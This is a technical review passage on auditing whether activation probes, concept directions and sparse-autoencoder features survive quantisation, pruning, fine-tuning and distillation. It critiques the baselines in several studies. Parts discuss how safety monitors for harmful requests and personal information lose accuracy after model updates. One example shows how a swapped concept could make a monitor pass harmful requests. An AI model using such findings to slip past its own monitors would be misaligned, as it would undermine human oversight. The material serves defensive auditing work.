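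In another experiment relevant to CKA, they removed the ten largest principal components from the activations of six models and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy hardly changed. OLMo-2-7B, for example, went from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten components, accuracy fell to between 16% and 23%, no better than guessing among four options. So the models could do this task without the directions that weigh most in CKA, because the information they needed was in the many smaller ones. This is only one task, but it suggests that the French example is plausible.

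A spectrum can show that a modified model uses many more or fewer directions than the original, which is a reason to look more closely, but it can't identify the concepts those directions carry. In the French example, both models have variances of 100 and 1, so the effective rank is 1.06 before and after the concept disappears. A higher rank also doesn't mean that a layer holds more information. If the modified model kept both axes and added independent noise of variance 1 to each, effective rank would rise from 1.06 to 1.10, even though French would become harder to read. A rise after quantisation may be only rounding error spread over many directions.

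## Tests for named concepts

A score for a whole layer doesn't identify which concept has changed. That requires labelled examples, such as 500 prompts that contain personal information and 500 that don't. Four tests use such labels, including the frozen probe and the refitted probe. The third test takes the cosine between the two models' directions for a concept, which measures how far the concept's direction has turned. The fourth test needs several concepts. It correlates the two models' tables of distances between concepts to show whether the concepts have kept their relative positions.

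### Frozen and refitted probes

The analyst splits the labelled examples into a training set and a test set, runs them all through both models, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then fits a logistic regression to the original model's training activations, which gives a score *w·x + b* for each activation *x*, with weights *w* and offset *b*. The frozen test applies the same *w* and *b*, with the same rescaling of coordinates, to the modified model's test activations. The refitted test uses new weights, fitted to the modified model's training activations, to score those same test activations.

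If the modification changes an activation from *x* to *x + δ*, the frozen probe's score changes by *w·δ*. When *w·δ* is about the same for every input, all scores shift together, so their order and the AUC stay the same, but a fixed threshold is now in the wrong place. When *w·δ* varies randomly between inputs, the scores of the two classes overlap more and the AUC falls. For example, if each class's scores follow a bell curve and the AUC is 0.93, random drift with as much variance as the scores within each class would lower the AUC to about 0.85.

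In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) created both kinds of failure in artificial data. A large shift in the scores left the AUC unchanged at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney weakened the concept's signal instead, a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37%. Plotting the modified model's scores against the original's distinguishes the two cases, because the slope stays at 1 after a pure shift but falls when the signal weakens.

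*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on quantised and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used five probes for each combination of four concepts and six layers, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights (BitsAndBytes) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
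| GPTQ or AWQ quantisation | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a 4-bit model) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the LoRA update into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the fine-tuning, not from how the model was served. The damage depended heavily on the concept. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of comparisons, but probes that separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts did so in only 8%. AUC understates the loss for a monitor that needs a low false-alarm rate. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024, while the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

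Refitted probes recovered most of the lost performance. In separate repairs, realigning the activations without labels fixed all 111 cases that needed it. Both results suggest that fine-tuning moved these concepts rather than erasing them.

*NeuroFilter* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning. Its probes for privacy attacks worked well on Qwen 2.5 32B at 4, 8 and 16 bits. On a fine-tuned version of the model, the probes lost accuracy at most layers, though not at several later ones.

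### The cosine between concept directions

If *v* and *v′* are the two models' concept directions, each a difference between class averages, the comparison is

cos *θ* = *v·v′* / (‖*v*‖ ‖*v′*‖).

Comparing the concept's shift in the two models by cosine similarity takes no classifier, but a large coordinate can hide a change in a small one. Suppose the concept shifts the first coordinate by 50 and the second by 1 in the original model, and by 50 and −1 in the modified one. The raw cosine is 0.999, even though the second shift has reversed. If the coordinates have standard deviations of 100 and 1, the second coordinate separated the classes better in the original model. Dividing each shift by its coordinate's standard deviation gives (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), whose cosine is −0.6.

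The averages also contain sampling noise, so two estimates of the same direction in the same model don't agree perfectly. Varshney calculates how well they should agree when the analyst splits the examples in half and estimates the direction from each half. Let there be *n* examples per class and *d* coordinates, and let *ρ* be the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation of a typical coordinate. The squared length of the true direction is then *ρ*², and noise adds 4*d*/*n* to the squared length of each estimate. The expected cosine is therefore about

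*ρ*² / (*ρ*² + 4*d*/*n*) = 1 / (1 + 4*d*/(*nρ*²)).

Varshney used 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts to measure *ρ* at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 coordinates, and found values between 33 and 61. For these values, the formula predicts cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, or angles of about 12 to 6 degrees, even though the model hasn't changed. The measured cosines were within 0.001 of the predictions.

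Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of 0.996 between the directions for refusing requests in a Llama-2-7B model before and after quantisation, but not how many prompts they used to compute it. Varshney estimates that directions computed from two halves of 100 prompts per class would have a cosine between 0.958 and 0.984, and that those from two halves of 1,024 would have one between 0.996 and 0.998. The reported 0.996 is therefore well above this noise floor if the sample was small, and at or slightly below it if the sample was large.

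Comparing the original with its quantised copy is less noisy on the same prompts than on different ones, because both averages share much of the sampling error. But quantisation adds errors that vary from prompt to prompt, so Varshney estimates the noise floor from the quantised model. With 89 prompts per class, the original's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the 8-bit copy's and 0.9647 with the 4-bit copy's. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The cosine between the original and the 4-bit copy is more than two standard deviations below that average, so Varshney concludes that the direction rotated. The test used one small model with simulated weight quantisation, and the rotation of about 15 degrees may not carry over to other schemes.

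The cosine between the old and new directions doesn't measure changes in length. If the direction shrinks to a tenth of its length while the spread of activations stays the same, the classes are ten times harder to separate, but the cosine is still 1. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) therefore records both the cosine and the length of the new direction's component along the old one.

### Distances among concepts

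To compare two models on *k* concepts, the analyst averages each model's activations for each concept and measures the distance between every pair of averages. This gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 distances per model, and the score is the correlation between the two models' lists of distances. The models can have different widths, so the test also works for a distilled student that is narrower than its teacher.

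The score can miss a swap between two concepts. Suppose concept A is at (−1, 0), B is at (1, 0) and C is at (0, 2). A and B are 2 apart, and each is √5 from C. Swapping A and B is a reflection, so every distance stays the same and the correlation is still 1. But a frozen probe that identifies A by a negative first coordinate would now label every A as B and every B as A. If A were "safe" and B "harmful", a monitor using this probe would pass all the harmful requests and flag all the safe ones.

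Adding concepts to this symmetrical example doesn't remove the problem. When two of *k* concepts, A and B, swap places, only 2(*k* − 2) distances can change. If the distances from A to the other concepts are unrelated to those from B, the correlation falls to about 0.64 for 10 concepts but only to 0.96 for 100. Correlating each concept's distances separately would reveal the swap, because the correlations for A and B would be near zero. It would still miss the three-concept case, so the frozen probe is also needed.

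Averages also leave out spread. The examples of two concepts can scatter until they overlap without changing their averages. The distance between the averages then stays the same, but the refitted probe fails to separate the concepts.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Distances | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | kept | The concept is in place and its measured relations survive |
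| passes | passes | changed | Its relations to other concepts are distorted |
| fails | passes | kept | The concept moved, and the relative layout survived |
| fails | passes | changed | The concept moved and its relations are distorted |
| fails | fails | kept or changed | A linear probe can no longer read it at this layer |
| passes | fails | kept or changed | The refit went wrong, often for lack of examples |

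The analyst should decide what counts as a failure before running the tests, as Duan did with the 0.05 limit. A pure shift is hard to classify because the frozen probe fails at its old threshold but passes on AUC.

### Probes carried from base to distilled models

Tsatsos applied three of these tests to one concept, the difference between safe and unsafe requests, in four base models and their distilled and instruction-tuned successors. He divided the XSTest prompts into eight groups, keeping safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words in the same group. He fitted each probe on seven groups, using only those groups to choose the layer, and tested it on the eighth.

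| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Angle between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
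| | Instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

In all eight successors, the refitted probe scored higher than the original probe had on the base model, so the concept had not become harder to read. The frozen probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the refitted one, a small drop for rotations of this size. The samples are small, though, and for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 0.045 relative to the base model. Tsatsos warns that the true interval is wider because the training groups overlap.

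The rotation angle was a poor predictor of how well the probe would transfer. The four distilled models had rotations of 30 to 35 degrees and AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.010. The two smallest rotations, both about 17 degrees, came with AUC changes of +0.006 and +0.027.

Directions for unrelated labels turned by similar amounts, so the rotation isn't specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three marked whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every family. These results don't establish that all the directions turned together, and a table of distances among concepts would help to settle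 that.

For the distilled models, the cosine depended on how Tsatsos scaled the coordinates:

| Base model | Both models scaled by the base model's spread | Each model scaled by its own spread | Unscaled (range over the eight test groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) |
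| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) |

The two scaled versions nearly agree. Without scaling, the 32B model's direction seems to turn by about 13 degrees instead of 30. Sampling noise had less effect, since correcting for it by splitting the prompts in half changed the cosine by at most 0.03. The cosines between the weight vectors of the base and refitted probes were lower, from 0.67 to 0.77. These are hard to interpret because Tsatsos didn't measure how much two probes fitted on the same model would differ.

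Tsatsos's results look more reassuring than Duan's, but the two studies agree where they overlap, since Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest prompts. Duan's less stable probes covered other concepts. Duan also included layers that Tsatsos's selection might have rejected, and read the last token of a chat-format prompt, where fine-tuning may change more than it does in raw text. A good result for harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a probe for personal information would survive.

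### Whether a refitted probe has found the model's concept

A refitted probe may learn a distinction the model doesn't represent, which is an old objection to probes. With 4,096 coordinates and 450 prompts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random. Testing on new prompts removes the simplest form of this problem, but if those prompts share words with the training prompts, the probe can still succeed by memorising which label went with which word.

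Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the researcher makes a control version by giving each distinct word a random label and using that label wherever the word occurs. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep a refitted probe linear.

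High selectivity supports the view that the activations encode the concept. Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the concept or something incidental (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The control can also be a poor match for the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so pure memorisation is the best strategy there.

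The method also assumes that the model can't help with a random control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where this assumption seems to fail. A probe that prompts the model scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe tested, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite.

A control should test for whatever shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could rely only on position. The study therefore fits control probes to the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes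 in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A modified model may lose a concept but still encode the words in the prompt. A refitted probe could then rebuild the concept from those words, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the concept had survived. Tsatsos's results allow a rough check, since he also trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best of these, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, while the probes refitted on the successors reached 0.881 to 0.958. The probes were clearly using more than spelling. But activations also encode that "murder" and "kill" are similar, which a classifier trained on character sequences from 450 prompts does not learn. A stricter baseline would therefore fit a probe to the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token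 before the first layer.

The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench prompts, where the base models' probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the refitted probe did worse on these prompts than the frozen one, scoring 0.735 against about 0.763. The refitted probe had evidently learned something specific to XSTest.

New data can lower a probe's score more than modifying the model does. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a study of how models fill in the parameters of tool calls, a probe scored 0.986 on its own checkpoint and 0.982 on the next, but the AUC for Qwen3-8B dropped to 0.770 on a different dataset. If a concept seems to have been lost, evaluators should therefore test the original model on the same new prompts before attributing the loss to the modification.

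### Fitting a region to each concept

Capsule Lens compares the cone-shaped regions that concepts occupy, rather than directions or classifiers. Tang and colleagues describe each region by its axis, its angular span and its range of activation lengths (norms). The span is the largest value of 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the axis and an example. Fitting a region takes no training, so they can refit every region at each checkpoint and measure how far the axis turned and whether the span or range changed.

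They used this to follow two models through reinforcement learning. One was Qwen2-VL, which answers questions about images, trained with PPO and a LoRA adapter. Almost all the turning in the axes of its visual concepts happened in the last layer, where they moved by about 13 degrees (a cosine distance of 0.026). Norms in that layer settled into a narrower range within 50 steps, and the spans hardly changed.

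Resampling the images gives a noise floor for this movement. In the language layers of Qwen2-VL-2B, axes fitted to two separate sets of images of the same concept differed by 0.0176 with 25 images per set and by 0.0044 with 100. With the 50 images the team normally used, the difference would be about 0.009. The measured movement is three times that. The real noise floor is probably lower, because each checkpoint can reuse the same images.

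What moved is less clear. In those layers, the regions contained about 95% of the held-out images that showed a concept, and the separation score was 0.507, where 0.5 means no separation. These averages imply that the regions also contained about 92% of the images without the concept. An axis for "zebra" therefore points roughly towards the average image. If training added the same vector to every image's activation, all the axes would turn, but no concept would move relative to any other. The results fit this explanation, since all the concept axes in the team's plot turned by similar amounts, between 0.018 and 0.033. For visual concepts, a moved region mainly shows that image activations moved. Fitting the same kind of region to images without the concept and comparing the two movements would show whether any of the movement was specific to the concept.

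Drawing tighter regions doesn't solve this. Tang and colleagues reduced the span and the range of norms to cover only the central 80% of the fitting examples on each measure. The separation score for visual concepts rose by just 0.06, and the regions lost about a third of the held-out members. Tighter regions helped more for concepts from mathematics problems, where the score rose by 0.20.

In the other case, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the GRPO algorithm on 500 grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. The axes of 18 mathematical concepts hardly moved, with an average change below 0.000007 at every layer tested. The clearest change was in the concept "minute". Its span in the last layer shrank from 0.711 to 0.594, which narrows the cone from about 73 degrees around its axis to 66. Tang and colleagues interpret this to mean that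 training sharpens a few concepts and leaves the rest unchanged.

A simpler explanation may be that one or two unusual uses of "minute" account for the change, because the span depends entirely on the example furthest from the axis. The span for "minute" fell to 84% of its old value, and in a separate check, dropping the furthest 5% of examples cut the average span further, to between 71% and 83% of its full value. The axis barely moved, which also suggests that most examples stayed where they were. The method's span curve, which gives the share of examples within each distance of the axis, could test this. If the whole curve moved inward, the concept became more compact, but if only the far end moved, a few outliers caused the change.

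## Feature dictionaries and compressed models

Probes cover only labelled concepts. Sparse autoencoders need no labels and give researchers thousands of features to compare between a model and its compressed copy. The published results seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things and some of their baselines are doubtful. In one study, almost half of the features in a 6-bit copy of Gemma-2-2B no longer followed the original closely. In another, dictionaries made for the original Gemma 3 models fitted the 4-bit copies almost as well as the originals.

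### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has an encoder and a decoder. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe the two steps, which in simplified notation are

*h* = *σ*(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*.

Here *x* is the activation on one token, and *h* is a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number in *h* is the strength of one feature on that token. The encoder computes these strengths, and *σ* sets the weak ones to zero. The decoder turns the strengths into *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. If feature 12 stands for French and feature 90 for legal language, *x̂* for a word in a French contract might be 6 times column 12 of *D*, plus 2 times column 90, plus the constant *c*.

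Training adjusts both matrices to reduce

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*h*₁| + |*h*₂| + …).

The first term penalises a poor approximation, the second penalises heavy use of features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* largest strengths to control sparsity directly. Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma models, uses a function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and sets any strength below it to zero.

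Each feature therefore has two vectors, a row of *E* used to compute its activation and a column of *D* that its activation scales in the reconstruction. These two vectors need not be parallel, just as a probe's weights need not be parallel to the concept's direction.

### One dictionary for both models

The simplest comparison leaves the original model's dictionary unchanged and applies it to both models. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through an original model and its quantised copies and encoded all the activations with the original's SAE. Each feature then has a strength *u*ₜ in the original and *v*ₜ in the copy for every token *t*. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

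*r* = Σ(*u*ₜ − *ū*)(*v*ₜ − *v̄*) / √(Σ(*u*ₜ − *ū*)² · Σ(*v*ₜ − *v̄*)²).

Duan classes a feature as survived if *r* is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is lower. If quantisation adds independent noise to a feature's strength, the noise has about 23% of the signal's variance at a correlation of 0.9 and three times the signal's variance at 0.5. Correlation ignores scale, so a feature that fires at exactly half its old strength on every token still has a correlation of 1, although an alarm with a fixed threshold might never go off.

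The experiments used Wikipedia text, layer 4 of Pythia-70M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The perplexity changes here come from short blocks of text.

| Bits per weight | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
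| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

Quantising Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity but degraded nearly a fifth of its features. With longer contexts, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%. Duan concludes that a team choosing a quantisation setting by perplexity alone could pick one that looks harmless but substantially changes the model's features.

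The survival figures depend heavily on the cut-off. Gemma's median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, just above the 0.9 cut-off. At 7 bits the median was 0.950, so a cut-off of 0.95 would fail about half of the features, compared with 19% at 0.9. Duan tested other cut-offs only for Pythia at 6 bits, where survival was 80.1% with a cut-off of 0.80, 73.1% with 0.85, 62.4% with 0.90 and 44.4% with 0.95. No Gemma feature fell below 0.5 at 6 bits, so the roughly half that missed the 0.9 cut-off are better described as degraded than lost.

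The percentages also leave out most of each dictionary's features. Duan counted only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 and 5,688 of Pythia's 32,768. A feature for a danger that Wikipedia articles rarely mention would probably be excluded.

### Did perplexity really miss the damage?

The original Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 459 when Duan cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 with windows of 2,048 tokens. Both look too high. Pythia-70M, about a thirtieth of the size, had a perplexity of 68 on blocks of 512 tokens, and a larger, newer model should predict Wikipedia better than that.

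Duan attributes the perplexity of 459 to short contexts, which do raise perplexity but are unlikely to explain all of it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also measured a very high perplexity, 410, for the unmodified Gemma-2-2B and called it anomalous. They too suspected the context length, but the smaller Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of only 17.7 in the same study. In tests by Gupte and colleagues, a Gemma-2-2B with half its weights pruned had a loss of 3.125, or a perplexity of about 23. Their texts may have been easier, but pruning should have raised the perplexity.

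One possible cause is a missing start token. Every text given to a Gemma model should begin with this special token, but cutting one long stream of tokens into blocks would leave most blocks without it. An easy way to test this would be to add the token to each block and measure perplexity again.

The baseline matters because a model that is working badly may make confident wrong predictions. Rounding noise could then lower perplexity just by making those predictions less confident. At 7 bits, perplexity fell consistently, by 6.3 to 6.7% on five random samples of the text, but all five shared the same set-up. The activations for the feature comparison came from 256-token blocks too, so Gemma's survival rates may also differ on text that the model handles normally.

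Pythia's baseline is more believable, and its perplexity got worse at every step. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by 2.3% while 13.7% of features degraded. This supports the claim that features can degrade noticeably when perplexity changes only slightly, which is weaker than the claim about Gemma.

Duan simulated quantisation by rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value, with one scale per output channel, and converting the result back to floating-point numbers. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values more carefully, and many 4-bit formats give each small group of weights its own scale, so an outlier reduces the precision of fewer other weights. A 4-bit model used in practice would therefore probably keep more than 12.4% of its features.

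The frozen-probe results in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* support the same conclusion, since 8-bit and 4-bit BitsAndBytes quantisation hardly changed the probes' AUC. If a probe starts with an AUC of 0.93, and noise reduces the correlation between its old and new scores to 0.9, its AUC falls to about 0.89 (assuming bell-shaped scores and classes of equal size). Quantisation evidently added much less noise to the labelled concepts in that study than to most of the features in Duan's 4-bit models. The quantiser may have been gentler, or the concepts may have had stronger signals.

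Survival also depended heavily on the layer. At layer 2 of Pythia-70M, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding and 94.7% survived 5-bit rounding. At layer 4 of the same models, only 62.4% and 38.0% did. This gap suggests that the result is largely specific to the layer, although Duan treats the second layer tested as confirmation that it isn't. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, so a survival rate measured at one layer is a poor guide to the whole model.

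Duan also compared the original model with itself, which gave a correlation of exactly 1. This rules out some errors in the code, but it isn't a useful noise floor, because even a harmless change to the weights would lower the correlation. Comparing two 16-bit formats of the same model would give a better noise floor.

### Which features are fragile

Duan could predict fairly accurately which features would survive 6-bit rounding, using only four statistics from the original model: how rarely a feature fires, its mean strength, its peak strength and the ratio of peak to mean. A logistic regression on these statistics had an AUC of 0.924 for Pythia and 0.971 for Gemma. Peak strength was the best single predictor. In Pythia, 13% of the quarter of features with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 96% of the quarter with the highest. In Gemma, the figures were 5% and 92%.

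This is what we would expect if rounding adds similar noise to every feature. Suppose a rare feature always fires at the same strength, and rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 whenever it fires. The correlation is 0.995 if the feature fires at strength 10, but only 0.89 if it fires at strength 2, so the weaker feature fails the test.

The individual coefficients in the regression are harder to interpret. Three of the four predictors are the logs of a feature's peak, its mean and the ratio of the two, so any one of them can be calculated from the other two. Rarity had the largest coefficient, with rarer features surviving better. But a higher mean also predicted better survival, and a rare feature with a high mean must fire strongly when it fires. The coefficients may therefore reflect firing strength again. Duan also warns against treating rarity as the main cause.

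Rounding and pruning affected mostly the same features. Duan pruned each model by deleting its smallest weights until its perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit version, which meant deleting 17.5% of the weights in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma. Duan then compared the list of features that failed to survive rounding with the list that failed to survive pruning. The overlap (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. Unrelated lists of the same lengths would have given about 0.24 and 0.37.

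The Gemma overlap of 0.79 is about the highest possible, given that pruning left 61.4% of features below the cut-off and rounding left 48.7%. Nearly every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. Some features therefore seem fragile under any small disturbance of the weights. An audit of one compression method could show which features are at risk under another, though not how many will fail.

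### A dictionary for each model

The other approach is to train a new dictionary on each model and look for matching entries. Borobia and colleagues did this for three models of one to two billion parameters, before and after pruning. They trained k-sparse autoencoders with *k* = 64 and counted two features from different dictionaries as a match if their decoder vectors were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

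They compared two ways to choose which weights to delete. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

| Model and share of weights deleted | Features matched: Wanda | Features matched: magnitude | Perplexity before | Perplexity: Wanda | Perplexity: magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
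| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 83.9% | 73.2% | 64.2 | 286 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 66.9% | 52.1% | 64.2 | 822 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 17.3% | 1.2% | 64.2 | 110,751 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 79.4% | 21.3% | 410 | 489 | 2,359 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 71.1% | 51.1% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 2,583 |

Wanda kept more matches in every row, and Borobia and colleagues recommend it to anyone who wants to interpret a pruned model. But in their own figures for Gemma 3, Wanda's perplexity at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity was two to three times that of magnitude pruning, which contradicts their claim that Wanda consistently gave better perplexity. Perhaps the matched features aren't the ones that matter most for prediction, or something went wrong when they applied Wanda to Gemma 3. The Llama result is also odd, because half of the model's features still had a match after magnitude pruning had left it barely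 able to predict text.

A more serious problem is that these dictionaries are not reproducible. When Borobia and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model from different random seeds, only 1.1 to 3.9% of features matched. They explain that many different sets of features can describe the same activations about equally well. Duan cites a similar finding by Paulo and Belrose.

Borobia and colleagues treat the seed result as a noise floor. At low sparsity, 50 to 80% of features matched between the original and pruned models, which is 18 to 29 times the average match rate between seeds. They take this gap as evidence that the matches reflect the models rather than the randomness of training.

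The 3% noise floor isn't comparable with the 50 to 80% matches between models, because the noise floor comes from different seeds, whereas the comparisons between models used seed 0 on both sides. A pruned model can hardly resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself, so if two seeds produce 3% matches on one model, they should produce about 3% or fewer across two models. Most of the 50 to 80% must therefore come from using the same seed.

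The most likely mechanism is that both dictionaries start from the same weights, since a seed normally fixes an autoencoder's initial weights. Feature 500, for example, would begin as the same vector in both. Using the same order of training data could add to the effect. Comparing an original model's dictionary from one seed with a pruned model's dictionary from another would settle the question, but Borobia and colleagues don't report this comparison.

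The match rates do fall steadily as pruning removes more weights. Two training runs with the same starting point will probably stay closer together when the two models produce similar activations, so the match rate may be a rough measure of how far the activations have changed. It shouldn't be read as the share of features that survived.

Shared seeds also cast doubt on the study's finding that rare features survive pruning much better than common ones. Borobia and colleagues sorted the features into fifths by how often they fire. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, the match rate fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. They hypothesise that common features depend on weights that many features share, while rare ones depend on more specialised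 weights.

A simpler possibility is that rare features match because their decoder vectors stay closer to their starting values, which both dictionaries would share. In a k-sparse autoencoder, a feature's decoder vector receives a training signal only from tokens on which the feature fires, so a rare feature's vector may move less during training. The feature would then have a match regardless of how pruning had changed the model. Comparing the trained vectors with their starting values would test this.

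Duan's experiment avoids this problem because it never retrains the dictionary. In that experiment too, the features that fire most often were the most fragile, which supports the direction of the effect in Borobia and colleagues' study, but not its size. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, so it needs no matching step.

### How well an old dictionary fits

Training new dictionaries is expensive, so several researchers have checked whether published ones still fit a compressed model. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

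FVU = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖².

Here *x* is the compressed model's activation, *x̂* is the dictionary's approximation of it, and *x̄* is the average activation. A value of 0 means a perfect fit, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than using the average activation.

Quantisation does almost no harm on this measure. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies published dictionaries to two Gemma 3 models quantised with BitsAndBytes.

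| Model | FVU: original | FVU: 8-bit | FVU: 4-bit | Rise in loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 | 2.7% |

The post includes a check that quantisation changed the activations enough to be detectable with the dictionary. The change was 1.10 to 1.87 times the dictionary's error on the original model. The post treats a low FVU as necessary for identifying features but not as proof that they are intact, and it leaves the comparison of individual features to future work.

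A low FVU does not guarantee that a pruned model still works. Borobia and colleagues used Wanda to delete half the weights of Gemma 3 1B and found that a published dictionary still had an FVU of only 0.024, compared with 0.011 on the original model. They conclude that such dictionaries remain usable at this sparsity. But the pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, so it could no longer predict text. The same pruning damaged Gemma 2 2B far less, only roughly doubling its perplexity, yet its dictionary had a higher FVU of 0.373, up from 0.267 before pruning.

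A few very large coordinates may explain the low values for Gemma 3. They account for most of the variance, so a dictionary that reproduces them well gets a good score even if it reproduces the rest poorly. The published dictionary left 1.1% of the variance in the original Gemma 3 1B unexplained, with only about 11 active features per token. Borobia and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on activations scaled so that every coordinate had the same variance, which makes the task harder. Those dictionaries left 36.7% unexplained with 64 features per token. They were also trained on only 1.5 million tokens of text, so scaling may not account for the whole difference.

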